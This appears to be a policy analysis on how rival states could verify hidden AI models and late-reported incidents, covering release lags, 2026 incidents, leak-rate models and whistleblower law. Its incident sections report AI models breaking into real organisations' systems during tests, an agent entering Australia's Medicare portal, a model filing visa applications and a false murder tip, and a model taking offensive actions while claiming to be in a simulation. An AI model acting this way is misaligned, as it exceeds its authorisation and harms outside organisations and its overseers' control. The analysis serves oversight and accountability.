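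Model 2's lead over released models depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, it scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) equates that to about a month of progress and suspects that it understates the gap. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If other internal models follow this pattern, a rival that estimates a hidden lead from general ability will underestimate the lead in AI research, the ability that matters most for building the next model.

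Outsiders have learned of other unreleased models by accident. An OpenAI model took part in the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it without naming it publicly. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025) reports that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI in July 2025. Developers therefore seem to release only a small minority of the models they train, although many of the 52 were probably minor variants. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had never released a model by mid-2026, so it could not appear in a table like this one.

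Recent lags also look shorter than they are. If a company releases half of its models after two months and the other half after ten, anyone who looks at the models it trained in the past six months will see only the quick releases and calculate an average lag of two months, when the true average is six. The short lags of 2026 therefore don't show that developers have become faster since GPT-4, because slower models from the same year may still be unreleased. Statisticians can correct for this only with unreleased models they know about, by treating each one's lag so far as a minimum. For Model 2, that minimum was about five months in early December if Anthropic kept to its plan.

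### Why developers release quickly or wait

Money is the main reason to release quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that developers recover a significant share of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that window lasts six months, a one-month delay takes away about a sixth of it. A rival can count on this pressure as long as private companies need the income, but it would have little effect on a government-funded project.

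Preparing a model for customers takes weeks even when nothing goes wrong, because engineers have to train it to refuse harmful requests and build the systems that make it cheap enough to run. Safety problems can add to the delay. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described delaying parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it didn't restart one large run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Waiting for safeguards after training lengthens the time a finished model stays unseen, but a pause in training doesn't necessarily do so, because it postpones the model's abilities as well as its release.

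Government testing can lengthen the public's wait for a model while letting officials see it sooner. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which American agencies can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The American government could then know about a model weeks before the Chinese government did, and would have something to notify. But the scheme's testing and access rules cover only models that a company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It says, without giving a source, that these hidden models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, which is close to the six weeks for Mythos Preview.

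The institute proposes that companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of their best undisclosed models and on how much computing power they devote to them. These reports would fit well with the monthly statements that states could exchange, because a government would have recent information from each developer to pass on.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that developers were testing too late, since a model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. Both leading American companies now run at least some checks earlier. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before giving its staff access, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that blocks internal use until it is complete. These checks could also help with notifications, because internal deployment has no clear first day. An agreement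 could make the notifiable event the end of a review that staff must wait for, since that has a definite date.

### Results from unreleased models

Published results can reveal a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before it expected to release that model. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

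On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, according to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. The same day, Google DeepMind posted a number theory proof that a team of AI agents had worked out using an internal version of Gemini 4, Radar Digital reported. Other Gemini 4 models were already on the market, but the public hadn't seen this one.

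A proof is unusually good evidence because a rival can check it without trusting the developer. Mathematicians in Beijing can verify the unit distance result as well as those in San Francisco can. If the proof is correct and new, someone at the company had a way of finding it by the publication date. Outsiders still have to rely mainly on the company's word about whether a model did the work and how much people guided it.

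The proof also reveals little about how reliable the model is. A company that tries 5,000 open problems with a model that solves one in a thousand can expect five successes. A much stronger model that solves half the problems it tries could produce five successes from ten attempts. A rival would need to know how many attempts failed to tell these models apart, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. The proof doesn't show how much compute went into training, whether the model is equally good at hacking or biology, or how many people inside the company use it.

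The date when the ability first existed is especially hard to work out. The publication date is only the latest possible date, because somebody first had to choose the problem, run the model, check the answer and write it up, and an earlier model might have succeeded if anyone had tried it on the problem. A developer could narrow the range by giving the same problem to older saved copies of its models and publishing the date of the earliest one that solved it. It could also timestamp a hash of each proof on the day the model found it. This would show when the company had the result, although the ability might still be months older.

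Mathematics is a convenient subject for such announcements because a famous proof brings prestige and does no obvious harm. A company whose model had designed a new pathogen would have strong reasons to keep the design secret. Papers are therefore poor evidence about some of the abilities that matter most to an agreement, and a lack of papers doesn't show that a model lacks those abilities.

### Automated research in secret

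A developer could stop releasing models and publishing papers if it gained more from using its best model than from selling it. Acharya and Delaney expect this incentive to withhold models to grow as AI takes over more research, because selling a model that speeds up research also speeds up competitors' work. In the second quarter of 2026, AI already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and staff produced eight times as much of it per person as they did on average before 2025, according to a company report cited by the America First Policy Institute.

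*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 online post, considers whether a company might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they surpass humans in every important field. According to the post, companies had rarely held back models much better than their public ones. But a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would care less about customers and more about thieves and about competitors who might race harder if they knew. Its government might want secrecy for military reasons, or the company might hide from its government to avoid being shut down or nationalised. If the explosion took only a few months, it could be over before outsiders reacted.

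A company might be able to keep so large a project secret, even though it would need money, buildings and people, which are all hard to hide. The author's middle estimate of the cost is $10–100 billion, within a range of $70 million to $2 trillion. A company might raise that from investors or earn it by selling weaker models while keeping the best one for itself. It would already have built most of its data centres, so outsiders would see nothing new.

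The author replies that a small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, whose every message the company could monitor and whose memories it could erase. In the earlier example of random exposure, 100 people who knew the secret created a risk of exposure of about 5% a month, the break-even level for deterrence. If AI did the work of 90 of them, the risk would fall to 0.5% a month, and a six-month project would have about a 3% chance of exposure.

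The author still thought a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely". One commenter was more sceptical, pointing out that the evidence so far was against secrecy. Competition reduces the value of a slightly better model, since cheaper ones can do much of the same work. If only one or two companies could carry out such a project, governments would know which ones to watch.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily without planning to release it, a small-scale version of what the post predicted. But Anthropic disclosed the model voluntarily, and the hidden lead was modest on the company's own general index. The secret project in the post would require a company willing to give up sales and keep a much larger lead secret for much longer.

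A long gap between releases might be a sign that a company is keeping a stronger model secret. Anthropic released stronger models in April, June and September 2026, so six months with nothing new would stand out. A company could avoid such a gap by releasing small models distilled from its secret one, which would keep customers satisfied and leave most of its chips free for research. Steady releases are therefore weak evidence that a company has no secret model. An outsider might notice that the company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but would first need to know how many requests the public models handle and how much computing each request takes.

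## The AI incidents of 2026 that were reported late

A company that needs customers has to release a model eventually, but it has no similar reason to publicise an incident. An incident becomes public only if someone notices it and reports it. In the second half of 2026, American developers disclosed several cases in which their models had entered or misused other people's computer systems weeks or months earlier. Enough dates are public to separate the discovery delay (the time before the developer knew of the incident) from the reporting delay (the time it then took to report it).

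Few of these reports, if any, clearly missed a legal deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, and that none so far had clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The cases therefore mostly show how companies behave when reporting is voluntary.

### Australia's Medicare portal

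The Medicare case has the most detailed public timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out day by day. An OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal on 18 June, when it was 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The discovery delay was therefore at most 55 days and the reporting delay at least 29.

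The notification then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email on Friday 11 September, began checking its claims on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. By the time those two offices heard, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

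Notifications between states could get lost in the same way unless each side named an office that can recognise an urgent message and pass it on.

OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The investigation involved reviewing billions of training and test runs, but the email OpenAI eventually sent was only five paragraphs long and offered a briefing to follow. OpenAI could probably have sent something similar in August.

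It also missed a chance to disclose the breach in person. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to the same account. Altman may not have known about it yet.

No outsider forced OpenAI to report the breach. Australian security agencies had not detected it, and the government has asked an inquiry to find out why. If OpenAI had said nothing, the breach might have stayed secret for years.

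### Four companies and one testing vendor

In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run by an outside company, Irregular. A fault in the test environment caused all four breaches. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. The developers disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July, OpenAI's and Meta's cases were public by the end of August, and Google confirmed its own on 18 September.

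This comparison is unusually close to a controlled one, because companies normally have different incidents and learn of them at different times. But Anthropic does not seem to have received the same warning as the others. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but at first it reached only two of the three. Anthropic says Irregular had not known of the fault before this review, so Irregular's warning to the other companies probably resulted from Anthropic's discovery.

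Google's model had also broken into three companies' systems, so the two developers had a similar amount to investigate. Anthropic disclosed its incidents publicly six days after identifying them. Google took about seven weeks from Irregular's warning, and Fischer and Presta note that it disclosed them only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. An unfinished investigation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Anthropic could present the discovery of its incidents as its own initiative, whereas Google would have had to say that a supplier had told it. Google may also have thought that a public announcement was unnecessary.

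After 30 July, Google had good reason to expect exposure. Anthropic had named Irregular publicly, and in August The Next Web linked the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to the same vendor. Any reporter could have guessed that Irregular had other customers, but Google still waited. In the model of concealment, a high chance of exposure deters a company only if a penalty follows, and no law penalized disclosing last.

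A supplier that works for several competitors can confirm events that each of them would rather describe alone. Irregular did this in September, when it said that the four companies' breaches were a single issue. American and Chinese developers are unlikely to share a testing company, so an agreement between their governments would probably lack this kind of confirmation.

### Early reports and later corrections

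Anthropic's quick report was incomplete and too favourable to the company. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned. One model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record of the run to make the evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

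The company's first review covered 141,006 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much wider search raised the total from three incidents to four. All four happened in tests built by the same vendor.

Waiting until September would have produced a better report, but the affected organisations would have gone two more months without knowing that someone had broken into their systems. Anthropic said in its July report that the report reflected its current understanding and that updates would follow. States could do the same by first sending a short notification that gives the date, the systems affected and what is still unknown, and sending a full report later.

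For that to work, an agreement would have to treat honest corrections differently from lies. Governments would wait until they were sure before notifying anyone if every error were treated as a lie. But if corrections never had consequences, a government could deliberately understate an incident and correct the record once it no longer mattered. One solution would be to require each side to keep the evidence behind its first notification, sealed with a cryptographic commitment, so inspectors could later check what it knew at the time.

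### Hugging Face and the European inquiry

The Hugging Face incident came out fastest. It happened in July and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, so the exposure lag was under three weeks. A developer gains little from staying silent if the victim can disclose the incident first, and Hugging Face had apparently detected this one. Anthropic implies this by listing its own victims' failure to detect anything as a difference between the two companies' cases.

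OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR to investigate. METR published its independent findings on 26 August, within two months of the incident. Most confirmations in the arms control cases took much longer, but METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which a rival state could not expect from a government with something to hide.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human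 direction’*. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. Its definition of a serious incident lists death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. In non-binding guidance, the Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

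Some lawyers go further and argue that the Act's research exemption covers model testing. If so, it would cover the incidents at Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests, which all happened while developers were testing models. A company would then have to report an accident with a released model, but not the same accident with a stronger model still in testing.

The dispute has already affected a later incident, known as RubyGems, for which OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv treats the omission as a breach of EU rules, although it acknowledges that the Act doesn't say exactly how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. Of these cases, this one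 comes closest to a missing notification confirmed by a regulator. But the AI Office could hardly punish OpenAI for not reporting without first establishing that it had a duty to do so. Washington and Beijing would have the same dispute over any incident that their agreement failed to define.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and nobody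 had compromised its systems.

For the May application, the discovery delay was roughly four to five months. The reporting delay was one to two and a half weeks, depending on which date "late September" refers to.

The State Department had the applications in its records from the day they arrived, and the police had the tip, but apparently neither knew that an AI model had sent them until Anthropic disclosed it. A victim can therefore hold all the evidence without recognising it. If a model's actions look like an ordinary person's, the developer's logs may be the only way to connect them to the model.

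Anthropic's first review, in July, could not be relied on to find the May application because its purpose was to find models that had reached the internet from sealed cybersecurity tests. If the US government had asked Anthropic in August for a list of incidents, the company could have given an honest answer that left this one out. A rival that learned of the incident in October would have had no easy way to tell whether Anthropic had hidden it or not known about it, which is why failures to report are so hard to punish.

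### How rarely company filings mention incidents

These cases are known because the developers eventually disclosed them. Researchers have tried to measure how often companies report AI incidents by comparing public incident databases with the reports that listed American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident.

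| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla chose 40 incidents from the last two groups and read all the relevant filings in full. They found no mentions that the search had missed. The few incidents that appeared in filings had mostly cost money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported a cost of about $304 million for one, and General Motors reported $478 million for its driverless-car company, Cruise.

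Only three of the 307 incidents had received a specific mention or a related legal mention in company filings within six months. The number rose to seven within 12 months and was still seven at 24 months, although some incidents were too recent for the full period to have passed. Even so, a company that has not mentioned an incident in its filings within a year probably never will.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), used AI models to compare 1,901 incidents with company filings and similarly found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. For 67% of system failures, filings had warned of the general type of risk involved, but they had done so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. This may be because investors have more reason to care about product failures than about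 harm to other people.

Neither study measures concealment, because both cover only incidents that had already become public through the press or some other route. SEC rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents probably don't meet that standard. Chincholikar and Chawla say they found no evidence of unlawful silence. They also excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

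The filings still show the risk of vague duties. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures were once associated with later breaches. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it. Monthly statements between governments could become similarly routine unless they had to name specific developers, dates and answers.

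Better-designed disclosure can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. The operators had to report specific facts, and inspectors already recorded violations, so they could not give general warnings instead.

### What followed exposure

The companies that reported late have so far faced mainly criticism and inquiries. Albanese called the delay and the manner of OpenAI's notification unacceptable, and said the Australian inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). A criminal charge might be hard to sustain. The main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a system without permission, which is hard to show when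 a model acted on its own. Australia's government also set up a taskforce and gained another argument for the AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027.

OpenAI introduced a framework in mid-September for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, including those in which models act without authorisation or evade oversight. By then it had told Australia about the breach, but the public did not yet know. The company may have been preparing for criticism, or it may have started work on the framework after the Hugging Face incident. Either way, the framework is voluntary and OpenAI can revise it.

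The US government also began with voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released in late September, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's Super Intelligence Force demanded that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this an obligation and said it would not tolerate delayed notification.

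As Curi and colleagues noted, the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. It also did not define "incident" or "immediately". The government may still be able to act on the threat, since the leaders of the force include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, whose agencies can investigate companies or take business elsewhere. But a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident knows how disclosure would hurt it and can't weigh that against an unknown penalty for silence, so it may hope that nobody finds out.

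The government's reaction could discourage future reports. After Anthropic came forward, the administration publicly described what the company's model had done as unauthorised and fraudulent. Investors had similarly punished companies that disclosed their own accounting irregularities.

If companies comply, their reports would go directly to the administration instead of possibly stopping at a state office. Washington could then choose to notify Beijing within days.

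### Did later reports come faster?

The table compares the cases that have enough dates to separate discovery from disclosure. It gives a range where a source gives only a month or part of a month.

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to public disclosure | What made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days | Anthropic's announcement |
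| Google's model in Irregular's tests | 8–13 weeks | About 7 weeks | A newspaper's question |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 6 weeks | The Australian prime minister |
| Anthropic's visa applications | 16–22 weeks for May, 3–9 for August | 1–3 weeks | Anthropic and the US government |

Reporting did not clearly speed up. In July, Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days, but in the autumn, when governments were paying far more attention, it took at least a week to tell the State Department. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within three weeks of it happening, but later took at least four weeks to report the Medicare breach after finding it. The cases also differed in urgency, since an organisation needs to know at once if a model has stolen its passwords, while news of a rejected visa application can wait.

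The August visa applications have the shortest discovery delay in the table, but this doesn't necessarily show progress. As with recent model releases, the cases that take longer to discover are not yet in the record. April and August incidents can't be compared fairly until well into 2027.

Developers took longer to find each of these incidents than to disclose it. If companies had been required to report incidents on the day they discovered them, the Medicare notification would have come about four weeks earlier, but Australia would still have waited eight weeks for it. To shorten the time to discovery, governments would have to require developers to monitor their models' actions as they happen, or at least to review the logs on a fixed schedule.

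Most of these discoveries also had a common trigger. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests, which probably led to Irregular's warning to the other companies. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident uncovered the Medicare breach. Several incidents from April, May and June therefore came to light within a few weeks of each other.

Months without bad news are therefore less reassuring to a rival than the earlier calculation suggested, because it assumed that a hidden event is equally likely to come out in any month. In early July 2026, the lack of reports about the spring tests meant very little, because hardly anyone was searching. A rival would learn more by asking when a developer last reviewed its records, and what it looked for, than by counting months without bad news.

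### Why these cases cannot prove deterrence

Researchers can't tell from the known cases whether the prospect of exposure deters concealment, because they don't know how many incidents developers found and decided not to report. Curi and colleagues observed that AI companies had been publishing more accounts of misbehaving models over the preceding weeks. That increase could mean that fear of exposure had made companies more honest, that models were misbehaving more often, or that companies had improved their searches while concealing the same share of what they found.

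Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of any one measure. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, Australia opened its inquiry on 24 September, and the White House accord followed within days. Every case in the table came before the White House demand of 9 October, so they provide no evidence of whether it works. If nothing had changed, there would still be a one in 20 chance that the next three reports would all come faster than the previous three.

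The penalties are also still uncertain. None of these inquiries has yet led to a known fine or criminal charge, so developers have mostly learned that a late report leads to apologies and bad headlines. If the AI Office imposes a large fine in 2027, companies may respond differently than they did to the events of 2026.

The developers in these cases were mostly slow rather than deceitful, and the incidents gave them no strategic advantage worth protecting. The cases show that even a well-meaning developer can leave a foreign government uninformed for three months. A government determined to deceive a rival could presumably keep an incident hidden for much longer.

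The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide better evidence. If auditors compare a developer's internal incident records with its reports to regulators, they can calculate the share of recorded incidents that it did not report. Repeating this each year would show whether that share falls as penalties become clearer. The comparison would still miss any incident that staff never wrote down.

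## What departing staff and whistleblowers reveal

Insiders may remember an incident that was never written down. They can supply dated facts, documents and judgements. A rival can compare a dated fact, such as the month a training run began, directly with a notification. Documents are even more useful because other people can check whether they are genuine. A judgement, such as the view that a company is reckless, may be well informed, but it can't show that a particular notification was false or missing.

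### The AI cases so far

Insiders at AI companies have mostly made public their judgements rather than specific events. The clearest exceptions are two events at OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that the New York Times reported in 2024. In June, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the approval of the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it about a year and a half after the test.

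In July, the newspaper reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology. Executives had told the staff at a meeting that April, 15 months before the report, but had not told the public or the FBI. They thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the breach and informed its board.

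No agreement between states required notice of either event, but such an agreement might cover similar events. The lags were also slightly longer than 14 months, the delay at which exposure stopped deterring concealment in the earlier example.

In May 2024, Vox reported on documents showing that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and the company released most former employees from the promise. *openai mojo*, a critical commentary, argues that as of July 2025 OpenAI had still not given up its power to stop former staff from selling their shares. An exit agreement is not a notifiable event, but these agreements gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet, so their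 silence was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who warned the public about risks after internal channels had failed. The letter described no specific event. OpenAI replied that it agreed that debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

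Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention and revealed even less about events. His posts, which accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Anthropic did not immediately comment. Its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes his sincerity easier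 to believe but doesn't give a rival anything to compare with a notification.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, was better placed to know of false statements. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In his essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should be run as carefully as nuclear plants. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson cited an already public failure, in which OpenAI did not stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

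None of these accounts of Robinson's departure mentions an incident missing from the reports, which is slightly reassuring. Suppose a rival thought there was a 10% chance that one of the reports concealed something serious and, if so, a 30% chance that Robinson would have known of it and said so. His silence would lower the 10% to about 7%. The drop is small because he might not have known, or might have felt bound by confidentiality.

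The case that may have involved a notifiable event is the hardest to judge. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It did not say what the information was (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

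The information could have been about an undisclosed incident or something trivial, and outsiders can't tell which. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported that the three researchers warned in the letter that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other employees. If so, the silence of OpenAI's staff should reassure a rival less than it did before October.

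### How likely a leak is

The physicist David Robert Grimes modelled the leaking of secrets in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of revealing it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of a random process, so the chance that the secret is out after t years is

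1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For the US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, he counted 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of about 0.0004%. The Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men's syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives about 0.025%.

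The same method gives a rough figure for an AI company. If about 400 people heard of the OpenAI hack in April 2023 and it became public 15 months later, p is about 0.2%. The table applies the three rates to a secret that 1,000 people know. The last column shows how many people would have to know a secret for it to have a 5% chance of exposure each month, the break-even level in the earlier model of concealment.

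| Source of the leak rate | Out within one year | Out within five years | People needed for 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 0.4% | 2% | 230,000 |
| FBI forensic science | 20% | 66% | 3,900 |
| OpenAI hack | 58% | 99% | 470 |

Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results because he wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would fail even if the people in them were very good at keeping secrets. But a rival that wants to know whether a secret training run would be exposed needs the most likely rate, and the evidence for that rate is poor.

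All these cases are secrets that leaked, so the true rates could be much lower. But the rate for the NSA could be higher, because the figure of 30,000 is roughly its whole staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew, each was a hundred times more likely to talk than Grimes estimated. The hack is weak evidence for a different reason: staff heard about it at a company meeting and had little reason to think that talking would endanger anyone.

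The model also assigns everyone the same fixed chance of talking, whatever the secret is. Snowden thought the surveillance was illegal, but engineers who believe a hidden training run is lawful and protects their country may see nothing to expose, and a government can choose people who think that way. The earlier example assumed each of 100 people had a 0.05% chance of talking in any month, or about 0.6% a year. That is three times the rate from the hack and about 1,500 times the rate from the NSA, so a project of 100 people would probably be much safer from leaks than the example suggested.

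### Who reports corporate fraud

Corporate fraud provides more whistleblowing cases than AI does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the company did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, more than journalists (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

Whistleblowers usually faced retaliation. Of the employees named in the study, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

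People who report fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. This is most useful in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries could explain part of that gap, but its size suggests that rewards lead employees to reveal what would otherwise stay hidden.

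Those rewards would be hard to copy in an AI agreement. A false notification doesn't produce money for the whistleblower to share, so the reward would have to come from a fund. If the rival state financed the fund, the whistleblower would look like a paid spy. A fund that both states financed in advance might avoid this, although the accused government could still refuse to let its citizens collect.

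### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who reported every month.

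The law would cover an employee who reported that a company had hidden an incident from the state. It probably wouldn't cover an engineer outside the safety team who knew of an undeclared training run, since such a run isn't in itself illegal or a catastrophic risk. It also doesn't protect people who go to the press.

EU law is broader. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers public disclosure in some cases, such as when the person first told the authorities and they took no appropriate action within three months. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. But the directive leaves national security and classified information to national law, and most people who build the leading models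 work in the United States or China.

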